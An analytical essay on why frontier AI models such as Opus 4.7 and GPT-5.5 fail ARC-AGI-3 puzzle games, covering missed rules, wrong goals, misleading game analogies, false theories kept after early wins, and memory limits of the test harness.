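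Opus most clearly lacked the rule connecting the two keys. It could have looked for the rule in a few actions by dipping the container, turning it once, dipping it again and comparing where the colour landed. It is harder to say whether Opus also overlooked the goal, because even a model that recognised the picture at the top left as a target could not act on that without knowing how rotation affects the paint. Opus also lacked a plan, but it could not have made one without the rule.

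In ARC Prize's human data, eight of 11 players finished all six levels of the game, and at least ten finished the first two. Two players got stuck after level 2, and most of those who got past it finished the game, so the early levels seem to be the main obstacle for people too.

### cn04: the wrong goal

Opus's run of cn04 went wrong at a different point. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the public games. The people playing cn04 talked about connecting shapes and about how the red endpoints should meet. At step 23, Opus discovered that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which is the right way to play. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as a sign of progress.

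So Opus had a usable rule but the wrong goal. Its planning may even have been reasonable, since a player who believes that overlapping the shapes wins the level will keep pushing them on top of each other.

The imaginary progress bar made the wrong goal harder to give up. A player who believes only in overlap can complete one, see that the level does not end, and try something else, but seeing a bar fill up as well gives the player a reason to continue. Some of these games have a strip at the edge of the screen that counts moves, so it changes whatever the player does. The foundation does not say what the top row of cn04 displays, but a deliberately useless move would have helped Opus test whether the row was related to its success.

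*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that handled a similar situation better. While playing sp80, it guessed that the goal was to fill three cups, planned its moves, and predicted that all three would fill. At step 74 they did, but the game gave no reward. The agent noted that full cups were not the winning condition and checked the move counter to make sure it had not run out of moves. Its first guess was as wrong as Opus's, but it had predicted a specific result that should have won the level, so it noticed when the win did not come.

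People also struggle with cn04. Only six of 12 finished it, though at least ten completed the first level, which Opus did not. One player recorded by Liu and colleagues believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but retracted this after finding that clicking the white endpoint was enough. Another said they understood how the shapes fit together only after completing the level.

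### How quickly people find the rule

Opus's run on cd82 is a failure because Opus never came to understand the game. It would be unfair to expect that understanding by step 6. Liu and colleagues measured how many actions passed between a mechanism first taking effect in a game and the player first showing a correct understanding of it. For people, the average was 91. Some of that delay reflects people not saying everything they think, but it is evidently normal to see effects for a long time before understanding them.

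People also explore more than AI agents do during this period. Exploring something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis made up 41% of people's information-seeking actions, compared with 11% of the agents'. Tests of a specific idea made up 49% in both groups. The comparison is rough because another 35.5% of the agents' actions combined several purposes, and the agents were mostly newer models with elaborate software around them.

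A model that tries only actions that fit its current theory can collect any number of confirmations, even if the theory is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) creates this situation deliberately by adapting a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player has 20 turns to discover a hidden category, such as "animal", but the opening examples all come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". A player who guesses "vertebrate" and keeps proposing vertebrates will hear "yes" every time. Only an example that violates the guess, such as three insects, can reveal that the rule is broader. Opus's moves in cn04 were like the vertebrate examples, since they made sense only if its theory was right.

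Two other studies compare how well people and models learn hidden rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people and five reasoning models in 43 small grid worlds. The 129 tasks involved filling in hidden frames, detecting changes or planning a route to a goal. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of task. They also spent a larger share of their actions on resets, which let a player repeat an experiment from the same starting point.

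*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested people and AI agents on repeated rounds of games with unfamiliar rules. After a disappointing round, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, and agents 22%. The agents' sequences of actions also varied less from round to round, with an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for people. Like Opus in cn04, the agents tended to stay with an approach that was not the best. This helped them in some games, because success depended on carrying out a long sequence precisely.

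### Could the models simply not see the game?

Another explanation is that the models never perceived the board clearly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main bottleneck in ARC-AGI-3. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the frame as a grid of numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. The foundation's standard harness also sends numbers.

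On a harder level of ls20, Banwait compared giving the model screenshots alone with giving it screenshots plus a briefing on what each object was and how the game worked. The model used its whole budget on objects that did nothing when it had only screenshots, but finished in six actions when it also had the briefing. Banwait counts this as further evidence for his view, but the briefing contained the rules, which the model could not have learned from a still picture. The result fits the foundation's diagnosis better because the model could plan well once it knew the rules. Both comparisons appear to rest on single runs, so they are suggestive at most.

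The foundation had already rejected the perception argument in *ARC-AGI-3*. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which suggests that the frame format alone does not prevent a model from playing well. However, the harness let the model examine earlier frames with Python code, which may have compensated for poor reading of the raw numbers. On bp35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

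Poor perception probably contributed to some failures, but it doesn't explain cd82 and cn04 well, since Opus correctly described the relevant effects there and went wrong afterwards.

### ls20 as Breakout, cd82 as Flood-It

The second error is easiest to see in ls20. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* describes the preview version of ls20 as a pathfinding game in which the player must match a target's colour, shape and rotation and reach it before running out of energy. Stepping on a switch can change an icon on the far side of the screen. Six of 13 people finished all seven levels.

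GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that the game was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The layout gave some support for this, as did the first level's three lives, a common feature of arcade games. GPT-5.5 had only numbers to work from, so it may have been able to detect only a rough likeness.

Such a likeness does harm because the model adopts other assumptions along with it. Once a model calls some blocks bricks, it has a theory of what they do (they break when hit), a goal (clear them all) and a plan (get the ball to them). Breakout provides all three things that were missing in cd82, but they are all wrong for ls20. The model then uses moves to check whether the paddle deflects the ball or the bricks can break. Each check counts against its score and uses up energy, and a negative result is easy to explain away, since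 the ball may not have reached the bricks yet.

A better test would have been to try moving up or down. The paddle in Breakout only moves sideways, while the player in ls20 moves through a maze, so a single vertical step would have been strong evidence that the game was not Breakout.

GPT-5.5 compared cd82 to falling sand and to Flood-It, a puzzle in which the player recolours a growing area until the whole board is one colour. The comparison partly fits, because cd82 involves pouring and changing colours, but the goals differ. A player who wants a uniform board has little reason to care which way the container faces, which is what matters in cd82. If GPT-5.5 acted on this idea, the analogy could have led it to miss the same rule that Opus missed without an analogy.

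The foundation also lists Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong, Boulder Dash, CoinRun and several other games that the models mentioned. The Decoder comments that a person who knows Breakout would almost never make such a mistake, but people do make similar ones. A player in the study by Liu and colleagues mistook an object in bp35 for a teleport pipe like those in Super Mario, tried it, and dropped the idea when the game responded differently.

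### General knowledge and literal analogies

Playing these games requires the core knowledge their designers built them on, and the foundation agrees that such general ideas should help. It objects to literal analogies, in which a model imports the rules of one particular game.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much different kinds of prior knowledge help people. The researchers built a simple platform game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They changed how things looked, and in one version how the ladders worked, but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

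| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space above, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
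| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No useful visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

Recognizing the objects helped people a great deal. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. When the objects' appearance was misleading, people took almost two minutes longer than with plain blocks. They did even worse when they could not tell where the objects were, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike, so these broad assumptions mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

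Banwait's work suggests a similar difference in ARC-AGI-3. He wrote a program that measures the geometry of a frame and guesses what each object is for. On 23 games he had not used to develop it, its measurements were always right, but its guesses from a single frame were right only 6% to 50% of the time. A player of these games can therefore rely on the shapes and positions it sees, but should test any idea about an object's purpose.

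### Does the analogy cause the failure?

The foundation writes that literal analogies "hijacked action selection", which implies that the model would have chosen better moves without them. But the model may have fallen back on a familiar game because it had no working rule. In that case, removing the analogy would not have improved its moves.

A model can fail without drawing an analogy to a known game. The foundation does not report that Opus mistook cd82 or cn04 for one. Liu and colleagues found outside analogies in some successful runs, 26 of 119 by AI agents (22%) and 37 of 144 by humans (26%). One agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another interpreted ft09 as Lights Out, a puzzle about switching lights on and off. Because these figures cover only successful runs, they do not show whether analogies are more common in failures.

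GPT-5.5's tentative remark about Breakout also proves little by itself. Liu and colleagues counted a false belief as an error only if the player had accepted it, which excludes guesses like this one. They found 593 false beliefs about game rules in the agents' 119 successful runs, and the agents later corrected 451 of them (76%). People had only 15 and corrected 11 (73%). The agents write down far more of their reasoning, so the difference in counts means little, but the similar correction rates suggest that a false belief is often harmless if the player keeps checking it.

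### Altered puzzles

The best evidence for the hijacking claim comes from experiments with altered versions of famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) took 25 classic logic puzzles and made 149 variants with different answers. Eleven language models scored nearly perfectly on the originals but much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution.

In an especially clear example, *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changes the well-known problem about multiplying rabbits so that the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the usual growth sequence.

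These models had all the information they needed, but they ignored a condition stated in the puzzle and gave the familiar solution. Still, the comparison with ARC-AGI-3 is loose. An altered puzzle repeats most of the original's wording, and a reader might reasonably suspect a misprint, whereas ls20 only vaguely resembles Breakout. The models are also older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Some of these collections also favour failure by design. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed contributors to check that large models still got the altered puzzle wrong. Failure rates on such puzzles therefore show that the error exists but exaggerate how common it is.

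*AutoEnv* (2025) applies the same idea to interactive games by reversing meanings so that, for example, a high number stands for a low one. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had been warned that such reversals might occur. In a simple treasure hunt with a limit of 40 steps, the game reported incorrect actions and gave no reward, but the agent kept to its old approach for many steps. This is closer to ls20 because the evidence against the familiar reading came from the agent's own moves.

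### Altered laws of nature

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that included GPT-5.5, points more towards the gap. It paired 20 classical scientific laws with altered versions that had, for instance, a different exponent or an added interaction between two quantities. The models received four observations and had to submit a formula. In one condition they chose between the original and the altered law, and in another they had to find the formula without candidates.

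With candidates, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 95% of attempts for both the original and the altered laws. Without candidates, it succeeded in 63.3% of attempts for the original laws and none for the altered ones. Its predictions for new cases scored 0.998 for the original laws and 0.426 for the altered ones, where 1 is perfect.

GPT-5.5 readily gave up the familiar law when it was given candidate laws to compare, which is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. However, it could not come up with the alternative itself. If the same is true of ls20, GPT-5.5 settled on Breakout because it had no better idea.

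The evidence has three limits. Being shown two candidates is a strong hint that the familiar law may be wrong, and a player of ls20 gets no such hint. The altered laws are also more complicated, so four observations may not have been enough to determine them. Success also required the exact formula, so the drop from 63.3% to zero overstates how much the predictions worsened.

### Analogies as a defence

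A third possibility is that a model turns to familiar examples to defend a mistake it has already made. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 293 failed attempts by three models from the Kimi and Qwen families at visual puzzles that require clicking and dragging. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the models' written reasoning, and one of the paper's authors agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 50.

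In 68% of attempts, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 66%, they relied on an invented idea of how such puzzles usually work, similar to what GPT-5.5 did with Breakout.

In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of these it went back to its first belief. It appealed to how such puzzles usually work in 89% of those 36 attempts, compared with 16% of the 31 attempts in which it never doubted itself. The model had already found the right answer in the 36 attempts, so it wasn't relying on the familiar pattern for lack of one. The pattern also doesn't seem to have caused the original mistake, since appeals to it would then be common in the attempts without doubt too. Length may explain part of the difference, because a model that argues with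 itself will usually write more, and these appeals rose from 41% in the shortest quarter of attempts to 85% in the longest.

### What would settle the question

The foundation could test its claim with the method Dubey and colleagues used on people. Without changing the rules, it could make one version of ls20 that lacks the row of blocks and the paddle, and another that looks even more like Breakout. If a model did equally badly in all versions, the analogy would be a result of not having found the rule. If it did better without the resemblance, the analogy would be making the model play worse. Each version would need many runs, because a model's play can vary a lot between runs.

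Researchers could use the recordings for an easier test. They could restart a run just before the model first mentions Breakout, remove that idea from its notes whenever it comes up, and compare the outcome with unedited runs from the same point. They could also give the model two descriptions of the game, one of them correct, to see whether it picks the correct one as reliably as GPT-5.5 did with the altered laws.

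The closest existing evidence comes from *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026). Rodionov had GPT-5.5 write a Python program that modeled each game and check it against all its observations so far. When GPT-5.5 carried out a plan, the software compared each predicted frame with the real one and stopped at the first difference. With this setup, GPT-5.5 finished all three games discussed here. It took 170 actions on cd82 and scored 96.34% on cn04 and 57.02% on ls20.

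GPT-5.5 knew Breakout and Flood-It just as well in these runs, so knowing them does not have to make a run fail. A wrong analogy does much less damage when the first failed prediction stops the plan. But Rodionov's setup also gave the model a lasting record of its ideas, which the standard harness may not have done, and he developed it mostly on ls20. The checks did not always work either. With the older GPT-5.4, the same system finished cd82 but completed only one of the six levels of cn04. Rodionov suspects that in failed runs the model settled early on a wrong or overly specific program and kept refining it instead of considering another.

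## Why winning a level did not help, and how the two models differed

Completing a level is the only clear sign of success that an ARC-AGI-3 game gives. In two runs that the ARC Prize Foundation describes, ka59 and ar25, Opus 4.7 completed the first level and then failed the second. The foundation calls this "solved the level, didn't learn the game". Opus won the first level of ka59 with a false theory and kept it, while in ar25 it apparently won with a correct rule but could not build on it.

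### ka59: a win with a false theory

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a study of an AI agent that can write programs to model each game, describes ka59 as a game about placing coloured pieces in matching sockets. The first level has two characters and two targets, and a click switches control between the characters. Opus identified this layout but misinterpreted a click as teleporting the active character.

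The foundation does not show which clicks gave Opus this idea, but the confusion may have come from how control switches between characters. When the player clicks the second character, control passes to it, so the active character is now where the player clicked, as it would be after a teleport. The two theories differ on what happens at the old position, which a teleport would leave empty, and on what happens when the player clicks an empty cell.

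Opus won the first level in 37 actions, not many more than the human baseline. The foundation calls this a coincidence, because Opus had misread a control and the level could be won anyway. In Level 2, the player has to match shapes and push pieces, but Opus still treated a click as a teleport. Its new theory, "click each target to fill it", followed naturally from the old one, since a character that can teleport anywhere should be able to teleport into a target. Opus kept clicking targets and never completed the level.

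The Decoder writes that Opus treated its win as confirmation of the teleport theory. That is plausible, but the foundation does not quote any passage in which Opus gives the win as a reason for believing the theory. Opus may also have held on to the theory simply because the harness kept returning it as part of Opus's notes.

Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, report similar behaviour in an early version of their agent. It won the first level of wa30 on a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the second by relying on the same theory. It also guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, listed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as true from then on.

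### ar25: a correct rule and a lost discovery

In May, the foundation reported that Opus correctly read the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4 and then won the first level, but in June it described that win as brute force. In Level 2, the player can also move the mirror's axis, which Opus discovered at step 227. If the first level took 136 actions, as the foundation reported in June, Opus discovered this about 90 actions into the second.

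Opus now had both rules that the foundation mentions for this level. Together, they let a player move the axis to change where a piece's mirror image appears. But Opus began to assume rules that the game does not have, about punching holes and needing a flip.

The foundation says the early wins in ar25 and ka59 hid a missing or distorted basic rule, but this explanation fits ar25 less well. The movable axis was new in Level 2, so Opus could not have learned about it by thinking harder about Level 1. Opus would have been right to conclude that it won Level 1 because the pieces mirror each other. Its more serious failure came after step 227, when it did not retain what it had just found.

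Wu and colleagues describe a related problem in m0r0, another game with mirrored controls. The direction that brings two markers together in Level 4 is reversed in Level 5 and reversed again in Level 6. In each of three runs with Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, the agent used the Level 4 direction again in Level 5. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that it had to specify the direction for each level, and it found the right one in Level 6 within a few actions. In the third, it replaced the old direction with the new one and was wrong again in Level 6.

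The belief was true in Level 4, so checking it there could not have exposed this error. A player needs to expect that some facts, such as the position of the axis in ar25, will change between levels, and to test them again.

### How much a win proves

*ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 1-in-355 chance of random play winning the first level of ls20 comes from a map of the states a player can reach and the moves between them. The designers were stricter about later levels, which had to remain unbeaten through a million random steps.

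Pure luck is still a poor explanation for Opus's wins. If all 25 public games had first levels as easy as the one in ls20, a random player would have to play the whole set about 14 times to expect a single win. In ka59, Opus had a wrong theory that was good enough for the level, and it also finished in close to the human number of actions, which would be unlikely with random clicking.

A win of this kind should raise a player's confidence in its theory only a little. Suppose a player thinks a click is equally likely to teleport the active character or to select another one, and it plays as if a click teleports. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how three different observations would change the player's confidence.

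| Observation | Probability if clicks teleport | Probability if clicks select | Confidence in teleporting, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player wins a forgiving level | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| The player wins a level that requires the real rule | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| The player clicks an empty cell and nothing moves | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The first result comes from Bayes' theorem: 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.55. A win on the forgiving level is only 1.2 times as likely under the teleport theory as under the selection theory, so it raises confidence in the teleport theory only from 0.5 to about 0.55. The uneventful click is 19 times as likely under the selection theory, so one such click is almost enough to decide between them.

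If acting on either theory were certain to win the level, winning would not change the player's confidence in either one. *Memento 3* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a rulebook for each game, makes the general point that observations rule out the theories they contradict but don't change the relative odds of the rest.

A win is better evidence about the goal, because it shows the player what a winning position looks like. Lehmann and colleagues describe a run of sk48 in which their agent, using Opus 4.8, had a program that accurately reproduced the effects of its moves but had never seen a win. It guessed at the goal from pictures at the edge of the screen, made long plans to reach each guess, and used 314 actions without completing a level. In ka59, by contrast, Opus 4.7 had seen a winning position but misunderstood the moves that led to it.

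People who complete the first level usually complete the second. ARC Prize lists the ten best human results for each public game, and in 243 of these 250 plays the person completed at least one level. In 229 of those 243 (94%), they also completed the second. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since the list leaves out the weakest players in games that more than ten people tried. In ka59, only five of the seven listed players who completed the first level completed the second. This fits the foundation's view that the first level is forgiving, though the sample is too small to show much. Since two people also got stuck on Level 2, Opus could have failed it without any false confidence from Level 1.

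### Checking the reason for a win

The foundation concludes that a model will carry its misconceptions forward unless it explicitly checks why it won. The foundation does not detail how to do this, but the ka59 run suggests a method. The model would review its moves and compare the results with its theory's predictions. It would then check whether a different theory could also explain the win and, if so, look for a move for which the two theories predict different results.

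Such a test barely lowers the score. With a human baseline of about 28 actions, a 38th action in the first level would have lowered Opus's score for the game by about 0.1 percentage points, while completing the second level at human speed would have added about 7.

Banwait's agent separates measurements of the grid from guesses about what objects do. Under what he calls the Measured–Guessed Rule, each guess comes with a single action that could test it. A wrong guess then uses up one action, whereas a model that treats the guess as fact may use up many.

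Rodionov's later study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), requires the agent to write a short report after every solved level. The report covers the main actions, useful clues, difficult observations, false hypotheses and the final form of the agent's model. The agent also keeps a description of its current model, including its reasons for believing the model and what it has not yet resolved. Opus could still have written a confident but mistaken report about ka59, so the procedure works only if the agent compares its account with the record.

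*Schema* (2026) shows why the comparison should cover the whole record. Its agent, like Rodionov's, writes a program of the game and tests it against everything that has happened so far. In one case, the agent changed its rule for identifying the active piece. The new rule predicted the current level better, but the program's agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Testing on the current level alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

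In the same study, when the software did not stop a plan after a failed prediction, 58% of the agent's actions across ten games came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. Opus's repeated clicks on targets in ka59 look similar, though Opus had no program to flag failed predictions.

A misreading can persist through several wins even in a much stronger system. Lehmann and colleagues followed GPT-5.6 Sol through ka59 with their software. The system won six levels before correcting its rule for selection clicks, the control that Opus had also misread. It made the correction on the final level, during a long stretch of reasoning in which it took only three actions, and it also went back to earlier levels for evidence about pushing. It then completed the level in 88 more actions.

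On Level 6, the same system had questioned an assumption before acting on it. Earlier levels had suggested that the game's pistons, which can carry pieces past obstacles, always extend downwards. The system searched all 6,888 positions it could reach under that assumption and found no solution. It then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that supports it. The first move of its new plan confirmed which way the pistons faced, but the system noted that it had not yet seen one carry a piece upwards. The 12th move confirmed that one could, and the system won in 45 actions, about a third of the human baseline of 132.

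### The two models on the same games

In ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, as Opus did, but did not use it to plan its moves. It kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, and went through Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), none of which is about reflection.

In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to. This was a better reading than Opus's, because a player who knows that control can switch has less reason to think a character teleported. But GPT-5.5 never committed to this reading either, while Opus won a level by acting on its worse theory.

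The foundation concludes from these runs that Opus is better at working out controls within a few moves but more likely to seize on a false rule and act on it aggressively. The foundation's other example of this is the cn04 run, with its imaginary progress bar. It says GPT-5.5 considers a wider range of ideas, so it is more likely to mention the right one but less likely to turn it into a plan.

Considering many ideas does not lower a model's score, and GPT-5.5's long list of games could even have helped if the model had used it to choose informative moves. For instance, moving one object affects a second object differently in Tetris than in a mirror puzzle. GPT-5.5 had already seen the mirror effect, so it had reason to drop Tetris.

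### What the foundation means by compression

The foundation summarizes the difference between the models as "Opus had the wrong compression, GPT-5.5 failed to compress." It does not define compression, but in this sense the word usually means replacing many observations with a short rule that accounts for them. In ar25, for example, the rule that the pieces move as mirror images of each other can replace a long record of which piece moved where.

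Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, the principle of minimum description length. It favours the theory with the smallest total of two quantities:

total length = length of the rule + length of the observations that remain to be described, given the rule

A theory that lists every observation leaves nothing unexplained, but it is as long as the record itself. A very short theory that is usually wrong needs a long list of exceptions. Useful rules lie between these extremes and also tend to predict new cases.

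On this account, the teleport theory was a good explanation of the first level of ka59, where it was short and apparently needed few exceptions. In the second level, each click that failed to fill a target was another exception, which made the theory a poor explanation, but Opus kept it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 had a short rule available but kept listing alternatives, so it had no single theory to plan from.

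Compression can also destroy evidence. Wu and colleagues' early agent repeatedly summarised its memory, reducing it from 2,416 entries to 106. A mistake in such a summary is hard to correct because the agent can no longer check it against the original observations. The team's later agents could always search a complete log of the game.

Good compression seems to have contributed to later success. ARC Prize reports that when GPT-6 Astra played the games, it recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact algebraic notation.

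### Does the contrast hold?

The foundation compares the two models directly on only two games, ka59 and ar25, and its remaining example, cn04, concerns Opus alone. It does not say how often either model behaved in the opposite way. It also does not give GPT-5.5's scores on ka59 and ar25, so readers cannot tell whether indecision kept GPT-5.5 from winning levels that Opus won.

Some of the foundation's other examples don't fit the contrast. In the second level of ar25, Opus found the right mechanic but then drifted to other ideas, which is the behaviour the foundation attributes to GPT-5.5. In cd82, GPT-5.5 "anchored on" ideas about sand and Flood-It, which seems closer to the foundation's description of Opus.

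A model can also waver and be stubborn at the same time. The Kimi and Qwen models that Ding and colleagues studied questioned their wrong beliefs in most attempts but rarely gave them up. If GPT-5.5 and Opus behave similarly, two readers could describe the same run in opposite ways, depending on whether they look for doubt or persistence.

The foundation used analysis mode only for GPT-5.5, which may also explain part of the difference between the models. A fairer comparison would give both models the same instructions, run each game several times, and count how many predictions fail before a model drops a theory.

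Results from other setups suggest that the contrast depends partly on the software. In Rodionov's first study, GPT-5.5 had to write its theory as a program, and it completed all of ar25 in 307 actions, scoring 100%. It evidently could commit to the mirror rule when the setup required a definite model. Rodionov suspected that in the failed runs the agent had committed early to a wrong model, which is the fault the foundation finds in Opus. He therefore proposed having the agent keep several models at once, which would make little sense if its main weakness were an inability to choose.

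Opus 4.7 also got much further in ar25 with other software. In the run by Wu and colleagues, it could search a full log of its actions and wrote a separate file of notes for each level. Its notes for ar25 go up to Level 8, the last level. Even its predecessor, Opus 4.6, won the game in 516 actions with software from the AI company Symbolica (2026). These results show that a false theory or a forgotten discovery did not have to end Opus's run at Level 2, though they don't show that Opus had stopped forming false theories.

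## How much the test setup contributed

Both models got much further in ar25 with software that kept a lasting record of the game. The standard harness kept far less, so some failures in the May runs may have come from lost information rather than poor reasoning.

### What the models could remember

*ARC-AGI-3* prints the models' complete instructions. The first four sentences tell the model to win the game and explain how to submit an action. Only the fifth is about memory: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

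A model could take that sentence as a chance to write itself notes, but the instructions don't suggest doing so, and the request for an exact action discourages it. Opus 4.7 wrote out its thinking anyway, while GPT-5.5 apparently answered with only the action names. The foundation did not add an explicit invitation to carry context forward until June.

In July, OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the games to two limits of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation.

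The second limit, 175,000 characters, holds at most 42 frames, because a frame has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. A model can therefore no longer see a move after about 40 turns, or sooner if it writes long replies. Some levels take much longer than that. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* gives a human baseline of 578 actions for level 6 of dc22. Even a model that matched this baseline would finish the level with more than nine-tenths of its moves out of view.

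Both limits probably applied to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as well, but the evidence is indirect. The ARC Prize Foundation states that both official scores came from the same standard harness. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes both limits as general features, based on running the harness's code as it stood on 21 September. That version is more than four months newer than the May analysis, but the public code repository's history should show the earlier one.

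The two models may also not have been tested on equal terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the unresolved question of whether the foundation used an older interface for OpenAI's model, one that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it also used the older interface in May, Opus may have kept more of its reasoning than GPT-5.5 for a second reason, besides its tendency to write that reasoning down.

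### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. Its products work the same way. The standard harness therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions that differed from both its training and its normal use.

For its experiment, OpenAI turned on two settings in its own interface. With retained reasoning, each new request refers to the previous response, and the service restores the thinking behind that response. With compaction, a summary replaces the older part of the conversation. OpenAI set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which makes little difference because each grid cell takes about one token.

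GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI observed that the model thought less before each move once it could build on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also recorded the model completing all six levels of one game with the two settings. According to the foundation's leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of that game.

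The experiment used a later, stronger model, so it does not show what GPT-5.5 would have scored with those settings. GPT-5.5 would have reached only about 1.2% if the settings had also tripled its official score, but about 25% if they had added the same 25 points. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of the two settings.

Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to separate the effects by changing the foundation's harness one part at a time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played four public games in each version, with these scores:

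| What the model keeps | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent turns only, with an invitation to take notes (close to the standard harness) | 18.11% | 5.44% | 6.45% | 6.94% | 9.24% |
| A summary of old turns, with the invitation | 100% | 100% | 11.21% | 41.11% | 63.08% |
| A summary of old turns, without the invitation | 18.06% | 100% | 14.29% | 12.95% | 36.32% |
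| A summary and private reasoning, without the invitation (Provider Adapter) | 100% | 100% | 14.29% | 73.02% | 71.83% |

On these figures, replacing truncation with a summary closed most of the gap, even though the model still lost its private reasoning. Inviting the model to take notes seems to have mattered too, and GPT-5.5 played before the foundation added that invitation.

These figures are uncertain, though, because each comes from a single run, and two runs of ft09 in the first version scored 58.17% and 18.11%. Another run of ft09 with a summary but no invitation reached 71.43% before it broke down, and counting it instead would raise that version's average to 49.67%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two official harnesses were already known to give very different results. The advantage of summaries over truncation is large enough to take seriously, but it remains unclear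 how much retained reasoning contributed separately.

### The May models with better memory

The closest evidence about GPT-5.5 comes from Rodionov's two studies of coding agents. In the first, the agent had to write and test a program of each game, and Rodionov reported that GPT-5.5 fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. In a simpler version from the second study, GPT-5.5 only had to keep a written description of the game. It scored 58.85% at the high reasoning setting and 72.51% at the next setting up.

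This version still gave GPT-5.5 much more than memory. The model had one continuous conversation, files that lasted for the whole game, and Python, which it could use to compare frames exactly or search for a route. It could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, more than the foundation's cutoff allows on most levels. It also played the public games, while the score of 0.43% came from the semi-private ones.

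These differences make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from memory. Rodionov compared four versions of the agent, some of which had to write, simplify or verify a program that models the game. At the high setting, GPT-5.5 scored between 51.16% and 65.64% across the four versions. The conversation, files and Python that all four shared probably account for more of the improvement than the features that differed.

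The nearest comparison for Anthropic's models is Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7. The foundation reported that it scored 4.9% on the public games with the standard harness. Lehmann and colleagues gave it a lasting record of the game and a workspace, without requiring it to model the game's rules, and it scored 79.07% on the same 25 games. Here too the software supplied more than memory, but both scores are for the same model on the same games. A model could evidently get a very low official score and still be able to solve most of the public games under better conditions.

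### Which errors forgetting would produce

A model that loses information can still do well if it can look the information up again. Lencevicius showed this in a simple artificial task in which a model saw a fact early on and needed it after it had dropped out of view. OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, which is close to guessing among the ten possible answers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 when it could look the fact up and in none when it could not.

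A player who forgets what a key does in an ARC-AGI-3 game can press it again, though this uses an action. The player cannot recover a forgotten line of thought or return to a finished level. Forgetting should therefore do the most harm when the player loses ideas, reasons and lessons from past levels. For the May runs this is an inference, because ARC Prize did not vary the models' memory in its analysis.

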